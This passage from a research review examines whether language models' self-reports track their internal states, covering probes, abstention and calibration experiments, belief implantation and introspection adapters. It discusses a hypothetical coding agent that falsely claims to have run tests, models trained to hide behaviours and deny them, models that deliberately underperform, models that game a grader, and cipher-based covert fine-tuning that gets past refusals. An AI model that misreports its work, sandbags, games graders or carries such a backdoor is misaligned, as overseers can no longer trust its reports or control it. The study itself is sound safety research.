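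The models' self-descriptions also depended heavily on format. Most of the trained self-description disappeared when Šekrst removed the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, a larger effect than any rewording of the question had. The markers carry no information about the model's state, so the simplest explanation is that removing them changed only what the model said about itself. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better as evidence than a trained affirmation. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than current assistants, though Šekrst cites a survey by DeTure that found denial to be a stable policy across 115 models.

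If denial hides a signal the model already has, training against denial should improve its reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested this on five models with about 1,000 pairs of answers. In one set, the preferred answer said the model had some functional counterpart of human inner states, and the rejected answer denied it. Training on this set improved all five models' ability to tell injected trials from ordinary ones at a moderate injection strength. Training the models to sound emotional mostly produced more false reports, and training them to hedge had no effect.

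It is less clear where in the model the denial acts. After the researchers removed the direction that produces refusals, the main gate responded to injections as before, which suggests that the denial acts elsewhere, perhaps closer to the answer. But some evidence carriers then tracked detection less closely, so removing the direction may have changed more than what the model says.

A model can also fail to report a state when information about it is plainly available. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a state associated with pain. The state changed the model's behaviour, and they could still read it from the activations at the point where the model forms its answer. They could also train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, however, no way of asking produced more reports than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage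 points. The model may have failed to report the state because it was trained to deny such states, or because it has no monitor that reads this one. In either case, the missing reports were not evidence that the state was absent.

### Making a model believe what it reads

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, show how much being told something can differ from believing it. When they put a false fact in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, the model often went along with it but almost always cited the prompt as the source. When they read the model's middle layers with a refinement of the logit lens, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more often than when the prompt contained no fact.

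Fine-tuning on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and textbook passages that treat the fact as true, had a deeper effect. The model then stated the fact as its own knowledge, and words for falsity rarely appeared in its middle layers. Such fine-tuning normally requires a new round of training for each set of facts, so Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model on documents about thousands of facts. They put each document's fact in a labelled slot in the prompt so that the model would learn to believe whatever the slot contained. After training on 10,000 facts, the model used new facts without citing the prompt in 86% of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. When a user challenged its beliefs, they were less robust than those from ordinary document training.

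These facts were about the world, not the model, so the study does not show whether an implanted belief would change a self-monitoring report. But an experimenter might be able to use the slot to make one copy of a model believe that a trial contains no injection, as the proposed test of the gates requires. If the model read this in an ordinary prompt instead, it might deny an injection only to comply with the prompt.

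Sutradhar and Roger also found a way to change the model's statement, possibly without changing its belief. When they rewarded the model for using a fact without mentioning the prompt, its measured rate of belief rose. They warn that this result is harder to trust because the training rewarded the behaviour they used as a sign of belief.

### Revising an estimate of one's own ability

Feedback on past performance gives a model evidence about itself. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts to solve Python tasks. Each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Before deciding whether to accept a contract, the model estimated its chance of success, and it learned the result of every contract it accepted. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. Its ability should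 have stayed roughly the same throughout, so the experiment comes close to holding ability fixed while the evidence about it changes.

The models differed in how much they learned. GPT 4.1's average estimate hardly changed, and it kept accepting too many contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became only somewhat less overconfident, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half, the rate that perfect self-knowledge would produce. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more as they gained experience. Every model was still overconfident at the ninth contract, with an average estimate above 50%.

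Sonnet 3.5's decisions changed more than the probabilities it stated. The belief guiding its decisions may have changed more than its statements did. Barkan and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the model was so averse to losses that a small fall in its estimate led it to decline many more contracts. Varying the penalty for failure would help distinguish these explanations. If the model still declined about half the contracts when failure carried no penalty, aversion to losses would not explain its caution.

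The models that improved did so mostly by becoming more cautious. They got little better at telling which tasks they could solve, so the feedback acted more like a changed threshold than a better monitor. A model may not need a monitor at all to estimate its ability, since it could infer that from its track record, as an outside observer would.

Barkan and colleagues also asked models to estimate their chance of success after every command during longer repairs to real software projects. This resembles the coding agent's situation, although the chance of success can change as the work proceeds. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only one of the ten models, GPT 4o, became substantially less overconfident. The newest models in the study were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so its results may not hold for current agents.

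### Induced confidence in people

An experiment on people shows more clearly how a belief about one's ability can affect a self-report. In *Manipulating Prior Beliefs Causally Induces Under- and Overconfidence*, Van Marcke and colleagues (2024) gave students three simple visual tasks, such as judging whether a display contained more red or blue dots. During training on each task, the students received fake scores that supposedly compared them with other people. Each student got good scores on one task, average scores on another and bad scores on the third.

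In the test that followed, the students received no feedback and rated their confidence from 1 to 6 after each choice. Mean confidence was 4.79 after good scores, 4.64 after average ones and 4.41 after bad ones, but accuracy did not differ. The evidence on response times was mixed. In a second experiment, training with honest feedback on easy or hard versions of a task also changed later confidence, but not accuracy or response times.

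Van Marcke and colleagues explain this with a model in which evidence builds up until a person makes a choice. In a simple version, the person's confidence in that choice is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2μx/σ²)),

where *x* is the accumulated evidence for the choice, σ measures the noise, and μ is how quickly the person *believes* they gather good evidence. The actual rate determines accuracy, and the believed rate determines how the person interprets the evidence. If 2μx/σ² is 2, confidence is 88%. If the person comes to believe that they gather evidence half as fast, the same evidence gives a confidence of 73%.

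On this account, the belief penetrates the process that produces the confidence report. But the students may instead have felt just as sure after bad scores and used the scale differently, choosing lower numbers. The fitted model allowed for individual differences in how students used the scale, but assumed that each student used it the same way across feedback conditions. *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023) argues more generally that tests of introspection need to separate the capacity itself from response biases and from the process the person is reporting on.

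The experiment also shows that beliefs based on false information can change a self-report. The fake scores contained no information about a student's performance, yet they changed the student's confidence. GPT 4.1 made the opposite mistake by largely ignoring real evidence of its failures.

### Separating the monitor, the belief and the statement

The cleanest way to hold a language model's state fixed is to change when it receives the document. In the experiments by Vogel and by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the document was in the message that received the injection. An experimenter could instead remove the vector and then put the document in the next message. Since information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, the activations for the injected message would be identical with and without the document, so any difference in the report would have to arise afterwards. The experimenter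 could also compare an immediate one-word answer with an answer that follows written reasoning. If the document changed only the second, it probably worked through the model's reasoning.

Measurements inside the model can help locate where the document changed the answer. The logit lens shows which answer a layer favours, but a stronger "yes" could be either the monitor's output or the model starting to form its statement. The activity of the evidence carriers and gates is more informative. If the document changed the answer but not this activity, it acted after that stage. A separate check, such as searching the middle layers for words related to falsity, would show whether the model accepted what the document said.

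Asking a model the same thing in different ways can reveal that its self-report depends more on how the question is asked than on the model's state. *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026) asked two Claude models for 30 estimates, such as the population of Senegal, after giving them a misleading figure. When asked what *could* bias the estimate, the models named the figure in almost every trial. When asked what had *actually changed* the estimate, they named the figure in 8.9% of trials if they answered before giving the estimate and 5.0% if they answered afterwards.

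The first question is about the prompt, so a model can answer it correctly without any information about itself. Answers to the second question were somewhat related to the figure's actual influence. The models named the figure in 41.7% of the trials in which their estimate had moved at least 15% towards it, compared with 4.5% of the other trials. Only 24 trials showed that much movement, so the evidence is limited. Asking about influences also seemed to change the state being reported, because the misleading figure affected the estimates less when the prompt included such a question.

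An experimenter could combine these methods on the coding agent by showing it the log only after its monitor has produced "I ran the tests". The experimenter would then ask whether the tests ran, ask what odds the agent would accept that they did, and let it choose whether to release the repair. The agent's bets and actions would show whether its belief had changed along with its statement. To learn whether the monitor had also changed, the experimenter would need to find the internal signal that preceded the first report and check whether it returned when the agent next had to report on the tests.

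## What a model registers about its own errors and what it says about them

A false report can persist because the information that would correct it never reaches the process that produces it. Agolli separates three kinds of information. A system *contains* any information that someone could in principle recover by examining its internal states. It *uses* information that affects which conclusions it reaches and which it keeps when challenged. Information is *available to the system's self-assessment* if it affects the system's judgements about whether its conclusions are justified.

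Suppose the coding agent's activations differ between sessions with a test run and sessions without one. The agent then contains information about whether a test ran. If this difference also makes the agent hold back an untested repair, the agent uses that information. But it may still write "I ran the tests" if the process that produces that sentence doesn't use the information. Agolli thinks people naturally assume that a thinker can use whatever makes it sensitive to error when it assesses itself, and argues that language models give reason to doubt this.

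These categories do not explain why some information fails to affect a self-assessment. The process that produces the self-assessment may be unable to use the information, or it may be able to use it but not do so. The self-assessment is encapsulated from the information only in the first case. Most of the relevant experiments study confidence in answers to factual questions, so they apply more directly to "I am confident that the repair works" than to "I ran the tests".

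### Errors that a probe can detect

The best-known evidence that models contain information about their errors that they don't report comes from small models that newer ones have long surpassed. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions in their own words. They marked the answers right or wrong and trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict the mark from the model's activations. The probe was most accurate when it used activations from the words that gave the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

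The score for each method is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one Mistral model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the probe scored 0.85. When the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and measured the probability of "true", the score was 0.74. They also calculated scores from the probabilities the model had given to the words of its answer. Using the better version of each method, the results for two models were:

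| Model and task | Probe | Model's own assessment | Word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B, pronouns | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B, pronouns | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B, maths | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

In maths, the probabilities Llama gave to its own words separated right answers from wrong ones quite well, but its self-assessment hardly reflected those probabilities.

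Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This raised the models' accuracy, by 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of error. The gains were large even on questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. Its activations distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question, yet it usually gave a wrong one. By Agolli's distinction, the model contained this information but did not use it to choose its answer.

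The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on answers the researchers had marked, while the model received no such feedback. The probe may also have learned cues specific to one set of questions. When Orgad and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, it rarely did better than the word probabilities alone. It transferred best between tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. They infer that models have several error signals, each specific to a skill, rather than one general signal. A monitor for all of the agent's work could not rely on just one of these signals.

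### Confidence that affects decisions

Other experiments test whether a model's confidence affects what it does. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had models answer a question and then gave them advice. They used Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, which are now old. According to Agolli, the confidence analyses used the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and found that the model was "exquisitely sensitive to contrary advice" below a sharp confidence threshold and abruptly became resistant above it. Seeing its own earlier answer also made a model more confident in that answer. But the models gave contrary advice more weight than Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, would justify.

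An experimenter could easily mistake a threshold like this for encapsulation. If the agent were very confident that it had run the tests, it might dismiss a log that it would have accepted if it were slightly less confident. An experimenter who tried only that level of confidence would wrongly conclude that the log could never affect the report.

The threshold also does not show that confidence *causes* a model to keep its answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this with decisions to abstain. Four models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and the researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the options. The models then saw the same questions with the option to abstain. GPT-4o's earlier confidence predicted its abstentions about ten times as strongly as question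 difficulty did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also added a vector for high or low confidence to the activations. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without the added vector, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme and 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme, so the extra answers did not come from better knowledge.

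It is less clear that the vector represented confidence. The researchers built it from trials that allowed abstention, comparing those in which the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with those in which it was only slightly more probable. The vector may therefore partly represent readiness to answer, which would make its effect on abstention less surprising.

Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated level. The models abstained more as the level rose, but did not follow the instruction exactly. For GPT-4o, the level at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

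level = 1.8 × confidence − 98,

with both in per cent. At a confidence of 80%, this gives 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have answered at any level below 80%.

In a separate prompt, each model rated its confidence in the answer it had given. These ratings were worse than the option probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they helped to predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities. Probes on Gemma's activations just before its answer could predict both the ratings and the probabilities, and knowing one barely improved the prediction of the other. Kumaran and colleagues infer that each reflects part of a richer internal state.

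That state contained little extra information about errors. A probe on the same activations separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the option probabilities. This does not contradict Orgad and colleagues, whose probes worked best later, on the words of the answer. So a rich internal representation of confidence is not necessarily a good guide to whether an answer is right.

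### Stated confidence and the cost of being wrong

If a model's stated confidence guided its decisions, the model should abstain more when mistakes cost more. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this on ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and abstaining earned nothing. A model with confidence *c* expects to gain *c* − λ(1 − *c*) points by answering, so it should answer only if

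*c* ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if it is at least 50% confident. The threshold rises to about 91% with a penalty of 10 and 99% with a penalty of 100.

Raising the penalty for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100 barely changed how often the models abstained or how confident they said they were. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67%. At penalties of 10 or more, only 25.6% of its decisions to answer or abstain were the right choice given its stated confidence. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

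Wang and colleagues then applied the rule on the models' behalf, using each model's stated confidence. On a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-mini's average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09. They conclude that models often have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to act on it. However, a model that always abstained would have scored 0, higher than any of the ten models scored on this test even with the rule. Much of the improvement may have come just from abstaining more often.

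These results are compatible with the evidence that confidence drives abstention, because a model can use its confidence to decide which questions to skip without becoming more cautious when the stakes rise. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) examined these abilities separately in 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told the models to abstain if their probability of being correct was below a threshold. With a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points.

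Moon also gave the models a proposed answer and the probability that it was correct, so they only had to compare this probability with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a measure where following the rule perfectly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0. Lack of access to their own confidence cannot explain this failure, because the prompt supplied the probability. Larger models may do better. Moon cites earlier work in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, although all of them would have scored higher at thresholds of 75% and 90% by always abstaining.

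If a programmer tells the coding agent to claim success only when it is 90% sure, the agent may therefore make fewer claims without consulting its confidence at all. Counting the claims would not show whether it had, so the programmer would have to vary the required level and check which claims disappeared.

### What stated confidence measures

A model's stated confidence may be closer to a prediction of what it will do than to an estimate of whether it is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested eight models, including newer ones that reason in writing, such as Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 Think. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence without knowing what would come next. It was then shown its answer and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the ratings scored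 an average of 0.16 higher at predicting this choice than at predicting correctness.

In Gemma 4 31B, a probe was applied to the activations just after the answer, before the model had seen the option to withhold it. The probe scored 0.94 at predicting whether the model would later withhold its answer, but only 0.66 at predicting whether the answer was correct. Pushing the activations along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answer, mainly because pushes towards low confidence made it withhold more often.

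Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer. One objection is that any graded signal that determines a choice will predict the choice better than it predicts the truth. To address this, Kumaran removed whatever the option probabilities could predict from the confidence ratings of the models that did not reason in writing. The remainder still predicted the choice (median score 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49).

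This does not fully answer the objection. A model might use one faulty estimate of whether it is right for both the rating and the choice. Errors in that estimate would then predict the choice but not correctness, as Kumaran found. On either explanation, the rating and the decision share information, so what a model uses and what its self-assessment can draw on are less separate than the results on penalties suggest.

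The coding agent's statement "I am confident that the repair works" might then be good evidence that the agent will release the repair but poor evidence that the repair works. A programmer who saw the agent act on its stated confidence could easily mistake this consistency for accuracy.

### Judgements about grammar

A model's statements about language can also differ from the information it uses to produce language. A model writes using the probabilities it gives to words, and researchers can use these to measure which of two sentences it prefers without asking it. The sentences need to have nearly the same meaning, like "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". Otherwise, as *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) explains, a difference in probability may reflect the meaning rather than the grammar.

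*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared these preferences with the answers 21 open models gave to questions such as which of two sentences was better English. The models had between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters and are now a generation or more old. The measured preferences and the stated answers both usually favoured the grammatical sentence, but they agreed only a little more than chance (about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On pairs that at least some models got wrong or judged differently, the correlation between the strengths of the stated and measured preferences never exceeded 0.25.

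If a model's answers drew on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random start. Song and colleagues found no such advantage for grammar or for choosing the next word, and so no sign of privileged access. They acknowledge that larger closed models might behave differently.

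However, the questions were about English, not the model. A model could answer correctly from descriptions of grammar in its training data, without using its own probabilities for the two sentences. The low agreement shows that models have more than one source of grammatical information. The disagreement would be better evidence of a failed self-report if the researchers had asked each model which sentence it was more likely to write.

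### Unavailable information and unused information

None of these results shows that a self-monitor is encapsulated. Sometimes the experiment makes the information unavailable. Moon, for example, asked models to assess their answers in a fresh chat, which contained the answer but none of the activations from the run that produced it, so the model could only reconstruct its earlier state by rereading the answer. An agent that assesses its work within the same session does not have this limitation.

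Within one session, a model's higher layers can usually access a signal from its lower layers, but the model may need training before it reports the signal. One model needed such training to report an injected state associated with pain.

The way a model has been trained to report can also hide what its monitor registers. On one benchmark, Gemma 4 gave more than 98% of its answers a confidence of 100. Ratings this uniform cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever the model registers internally. Overconfidence that raises every rating by the same amount is less damaging because it leaves their order unchanged, so it would not by itself explain the low self-assessment scores that Orgad and colleagues found.

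A probe may also find a signal that the model never uses. Such a signal is not a belief, so a report that doesn't reflect it is not evidence that the system's beliefs fail to correct its reports.

To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would first train a probe on several kinds of task and test it on others. If the probe predicted errors on the new tasks no better than simple cues such as topic or word probabilities, the supposed error signal would be too narrow to provide much evidence about the model's self-monitoring.

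If the signal did transfer, the experimenter could strengthen or weaken it directly. Agolli proposes doing this after a critic has challenged the model's conclusion, while holding the criticism fixed. If the change affected whether the model kept its conclusion but not whether it judged the conclusion justified, the model would be using information that did not affect its self-assessment. Agolli adds a reverse test, in which the signal stays fixed and the critic's track record varies. If that changed the self-assessment but not whether the model kept its conclusion when the signal was strong, keeping a conclusion and judging it justified would seem to rely on different grounds.

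Even this result would not show whether the information was unavailable or just unused. To find out, the experimenter could keep the signal fixed and vary how the model assesses itself, for instance by asking for a bet instead of a rating or by letting it reason in writing. If any of these changes made the self-assessment follow the signal, the information was already available. A stronger attempt would be to train the model to report the signal on some topics and test it on others, but success would be ambiguous because the training might have created a new route for the information. If every attempt failed, encapsulation would be more likely but not proved.

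The experimenter could also state the signal in the prompt, for example by telling the model that an internal check gives its answer a 30% chance of being right. If the model used this information when it was stated in words but not when it was present only in its activations, it probably had trouble accessing the signal. If it didn't use the information in either form, the problem was more likely in how it used information it could access. To rule out mere compliance with the prompt, the experimenter would need to include false statements from sources with different track records.

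Almost all of this evidence concerns whether an answer is *correct*. Agolli points out that no study has yet measured a signal of whether the reasoning behind an answer was *sound*. This matters for reports like the agent's "I ran the tests", because a repair can work even if nobody tested it. The agent could have and use an accurate signal that its repair works, and that signal still wouldn't help it correct a false report that it ran the tests.

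## Reporters trained separately to describe a model's behaviour

A model may contain a signal that it reports only after training. Several research groups have done this training, so they know how the monitor was made and what it learned from. Most of the reports describe a tendency, such as "I add errors when asked to fix spelling", rather than a single event, such as "I ran the tests". For the coding agent, a report of a tendency would be "I sometimes claim to have run tests when I haven't".

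### Building an introspection adapter

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built the monitor as an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that changes what a trained model does. They proceeded in three steps:

1. **Implant known behaviours.** They made hundreds of copies of one model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, and gave each a behaviour. To do this, they instructed a model to behave in a certain way, kept the answers that complied, and fine-tuned a copy on them. One copy mentioned tidal pools in any context, another added errors only when asked to fix spelling, and a third played down fire risks. For some kinds of behaviour, the researchers removed answers that named the behaviour or rewrote them, so that a copy could not pick up the description from its training text.
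2. **Train one adapter for all the copies.** They attached the same adapter to each copy and asked a general question, such as whether it had any unusual characteristics. They then adjusted the adapter to make a correct first-person description more probable, leaving the copy's own weights fixed.
3. **Refine the adapter against invented reports.** They let the adapter describe copies they had held back, and another model scored each description from 1 to 10 for accuracy. They then trained the adapter to prefer descriptions that scored at least 7 over descriptions that scored at least two points lower.

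In the second step, the adapter minimises the average of

−log *p*(description | question),

where *p* is the probability given by the original model plus the copy's changes plus the adapter. Many copies receive similar questions but need different answers, so a shared adapter can do well only if its answer depends on the copy it is attached to.

### True and invented reports

Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or covertly promoting a country's interests, and not to confess to them. An AI investigator questioned each model using various tools and made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter itself produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

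A harder test used covert fine-tuning, in which an attacker teaches a model a cipher and then trains it to answer harmful requests written in that cipher, while it still behaves normally in plain text. The adapter had not been trained on ciphers or on models trained not to refuse. Shenoy and colleagues used another model to condense the adapter's reports on nine such models into five guesses per model. At least one of the five was right 57.8% of the time, and the method succeeded at least once for seven of the nine models. The adapter's individual reports were right only 7 to 28% of the time, and they described the failure to refuse but not the cipher.

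The adapters also report behaviours that the model does not have, often ones from their own training set. This is especially common when the adapter is attached to the original model, which has no implanted behaviour. In one of the covert fine-tuning cases, the correct guess came second, after a false claim that the model played down medical emergencies. Shenoy and colleagues point out that their usual measure, the share of answers that correctly describe the behaviour, counts only true reports. An adapter could therefore score well on it and still report implanted behaviours in many models that have none.

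Some reports combine a real signal with invented details. The UK AI Security Institute had produced two models that deliberately underperformed. Some form of deliberate underperformance was reported in 33.0% of the adapter's answers about these models, compared with 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models that did not underperform. But the answers reporting it typically described a model that answered wrongly unless the user supplied a password, a detail from the adapter's training examples, not these models. Shenoy and colleagues caution that the two models may share some feature with those examples that is unrelated to underperformance. The models that detected a concept injection but guessed "apple" made a similar mistake.

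The adapter was also better at describing separate habits than the goal behind them. A model trained to exploit the biases of an automatic grader had 52 related behaviours. The model reported 16 of them with the adapter and two without it, but even with the adapter it never reported that it was trying to please the grader.

### Information the model already contains

Shenoy and colleagues think that the adapter mostly brings out information the model already has. Their main evidence is that very small adapters work. An adapter of *rank* *r* changes a layer's weights *W* to

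*W* + (α/*r*)*BA*,

where α is a fixed scale and *A* and *B* are narrow matrices that the training adjusts. A layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs has 25 million weights, but a rank-1 adapter for it has only 10,000. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter in every layer.

The researchers also used the logit lens to examine a copy of the model that added a safety warning to every sentence. Without an adapter, words about hazards and protective gear appeared in the middle layers but faded before the last layers. With the adapter, these words became more prominent and persisted through the last layers. The adapter may therefore have helped an existing signal reach the model's statement about its behaviour. However, the words could also have appeared because the model was preparing to write a warning,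 which would not require any representation of its own habit.

Larger models benefited more from an adapter. Across three sizes of Qwen3, the share of correct descriptions with the adapter rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size.

Models sometimes describe a learned behaviour without being trained to. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* recounts a 2025 finding by Jan Betley and colleagues that a model fine-tuned on insecure code could state that its code was insecure. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with rank-1 adapters that taught only the behaviour. Models trained to take risks described themselves accurately in all test answers, and models trained to write insecure code did so in 85%.

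These models have no separate reporter, because the same small change to the weights produces both the behaviour and the self-description. Bozoukov and colleagues could replace the adapter with a single vector added to the activations, so the models may not be monitoring themselves at all. A vector that pushes a model towards risk might also make it answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety, just as an injection can make a small model say "yes" to anything. The insecure-code result is harder to explain this way, since the model has to call its own code vulnerable.

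The vectors for risk-taking and insecure code pointed in almost unrelated directions. When Bozoukov and colleagues added the vector for one behaviour and asked the model about the other, only 10 to 22% of answers counted as self-aware. If these models monitor themselves, they seem to do so separately for each behaviour.

### How far the training carries over

A reporter is most useful if it can describe behaviour its developers did not anticipate. Training Qwen3-14B adapters on seven categories of behaviour instead of one raised the share of correct descriptions from 20.5% to 64.4% for new behaviours of similar kinds. On AuditBench, the share rose only from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five and then levelled off.

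The adapters were also worse at describing behaviours that the original model already had. When Shenoy and colleagues implanted two AuditBench behaviours after training the adapter, it described them in 22% and 26% of its answers. These figures fell to 8% and 10% when the original model had the behaviours throughout the adapter's training. This would limit an adapter's usefulness for the coding agent if the agent's habit of overstating test runs came from its ordinary training rather than from recent fine-tuning.

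*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* trained models to report a current state instead of a tendency. The researchers injected a concept into one of ten sentences and trained small Llama models to say which one. In the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, average accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. Accuracy reached only 28.2% when the researchers injected the concept at the same layer throughout training instead of varying the layer.

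They then asked which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, a question the training had not covered. The 1-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which is only about what guessing would give (50%), though the paper presents the rise as transfer to a new task. In training, every answer began with a statement that the model had detected an injection, so the model had no opportunity to learn to report that there was none. Introspection adapters often get that kind of report wrong.

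### Reports that follow the behaviour

A reporter that had memorised a description would keep giving it after the behaviour changed. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward* with models that predicted their own answers. They trained each model on about 30,000 questions about what it would do in a hypothetical case, such as what the second character of its answer would be. The model had to reply without writing out its reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of task rose from 32.6% before this training to 49.4% after.

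Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned the trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how GPT-4o answered, and its predictions of its own behaviour partly followed the change, even though the new training included no questions about that behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

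The same study compared these models with an outside reporter. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, reached 31.8%. Giving GPT-4o more examples did not close the gap. But Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would be swayed by hints or by a follow-up such as "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Models also failed to predict features of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behaviour by internally simulating its answer, which would be feasible only for short answers.

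If they are right, contrary information would correct a prediction only by changing the simulated answer. Telling the model "you now answer like Claude" might not change its prediction unless it also made the model answer like Claude.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a common cause of a behaviour and the report about it. They trained models to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, each with hidden preferences about five features. The value of a product to a character is

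*U* = Σ *p*ᔹ*x*ᔹ,

where *x*ᔹ is a feature rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and *p*ᔹ is the character's weight for it. For example, a character might give noise a weight of −100 and price a weight of −40. A washing machine with noise 0.2 and price 0.9 then has a value of −56, while one with noise 0.6 and price 0.3 has a value of −72, so the character prefers the quieter one.

The model learned only from the correct choices and never saw the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked it to state the weights. They called a report *faithful* if it matched the weights implied by the model's choices, and *grounded* if it arose from the process that produced those choices. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned the behaviour long before it could report it. After 1,000 training steps, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation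 of only 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

Gemma 4 models did not show this delay, although their reports were faithful only in some training runs of the larger model. Qwen's early reports were much better when it could reason in writing before answering.

The late, faithful version of Qwen stored the preferences about five or six layers earlier than the unfaithful one. To test whether this mattered, Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a smaller, 40-layer Qwen model. Its reports became much more faithful than when they trained later layers too. Training only late layers did not have this effect.

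They then built 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, each with one faithful and one unfaithful model, and estimated how much each part of a small adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports. In the faithful models, both the choices and the reports relied most on layer 38. In the unfaithful models, the reports still relied most on layer 38, but the choices relied most on layer 49. A natural explanation is that information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so a reporting process in layer 38 cannot use a preference stored in layer 49.

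The faithful models averaged 0.34 and the unfaithful ones 0.08 on a scale where 1 means that the same components matter in the same proportions for both tasks. The two groups overlapped, so a model's score doesn't show whether its report is grounded. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that some faithful models with low scores may be confabulating correctly.

Grounding affects what a correction can achieve. If a model's choices and its reports about them share a nearby cause, changing that cause should change both. If they depend on separate stores of information, changing either one could leave the other as it was.

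### Contrary information in the context

When a classifier outside the model reads a fixed set of activations, the coding agent's log can affect its report only by changing those activations. An introspection adapter runs inside the model, so it can in principle use whatever the model has read or concluded. But its training does little to encourage this. The training questions were about the model's behaviour and came with no evidence about it, so the adapter never had to weigh a record against the signal from the copy's weights.

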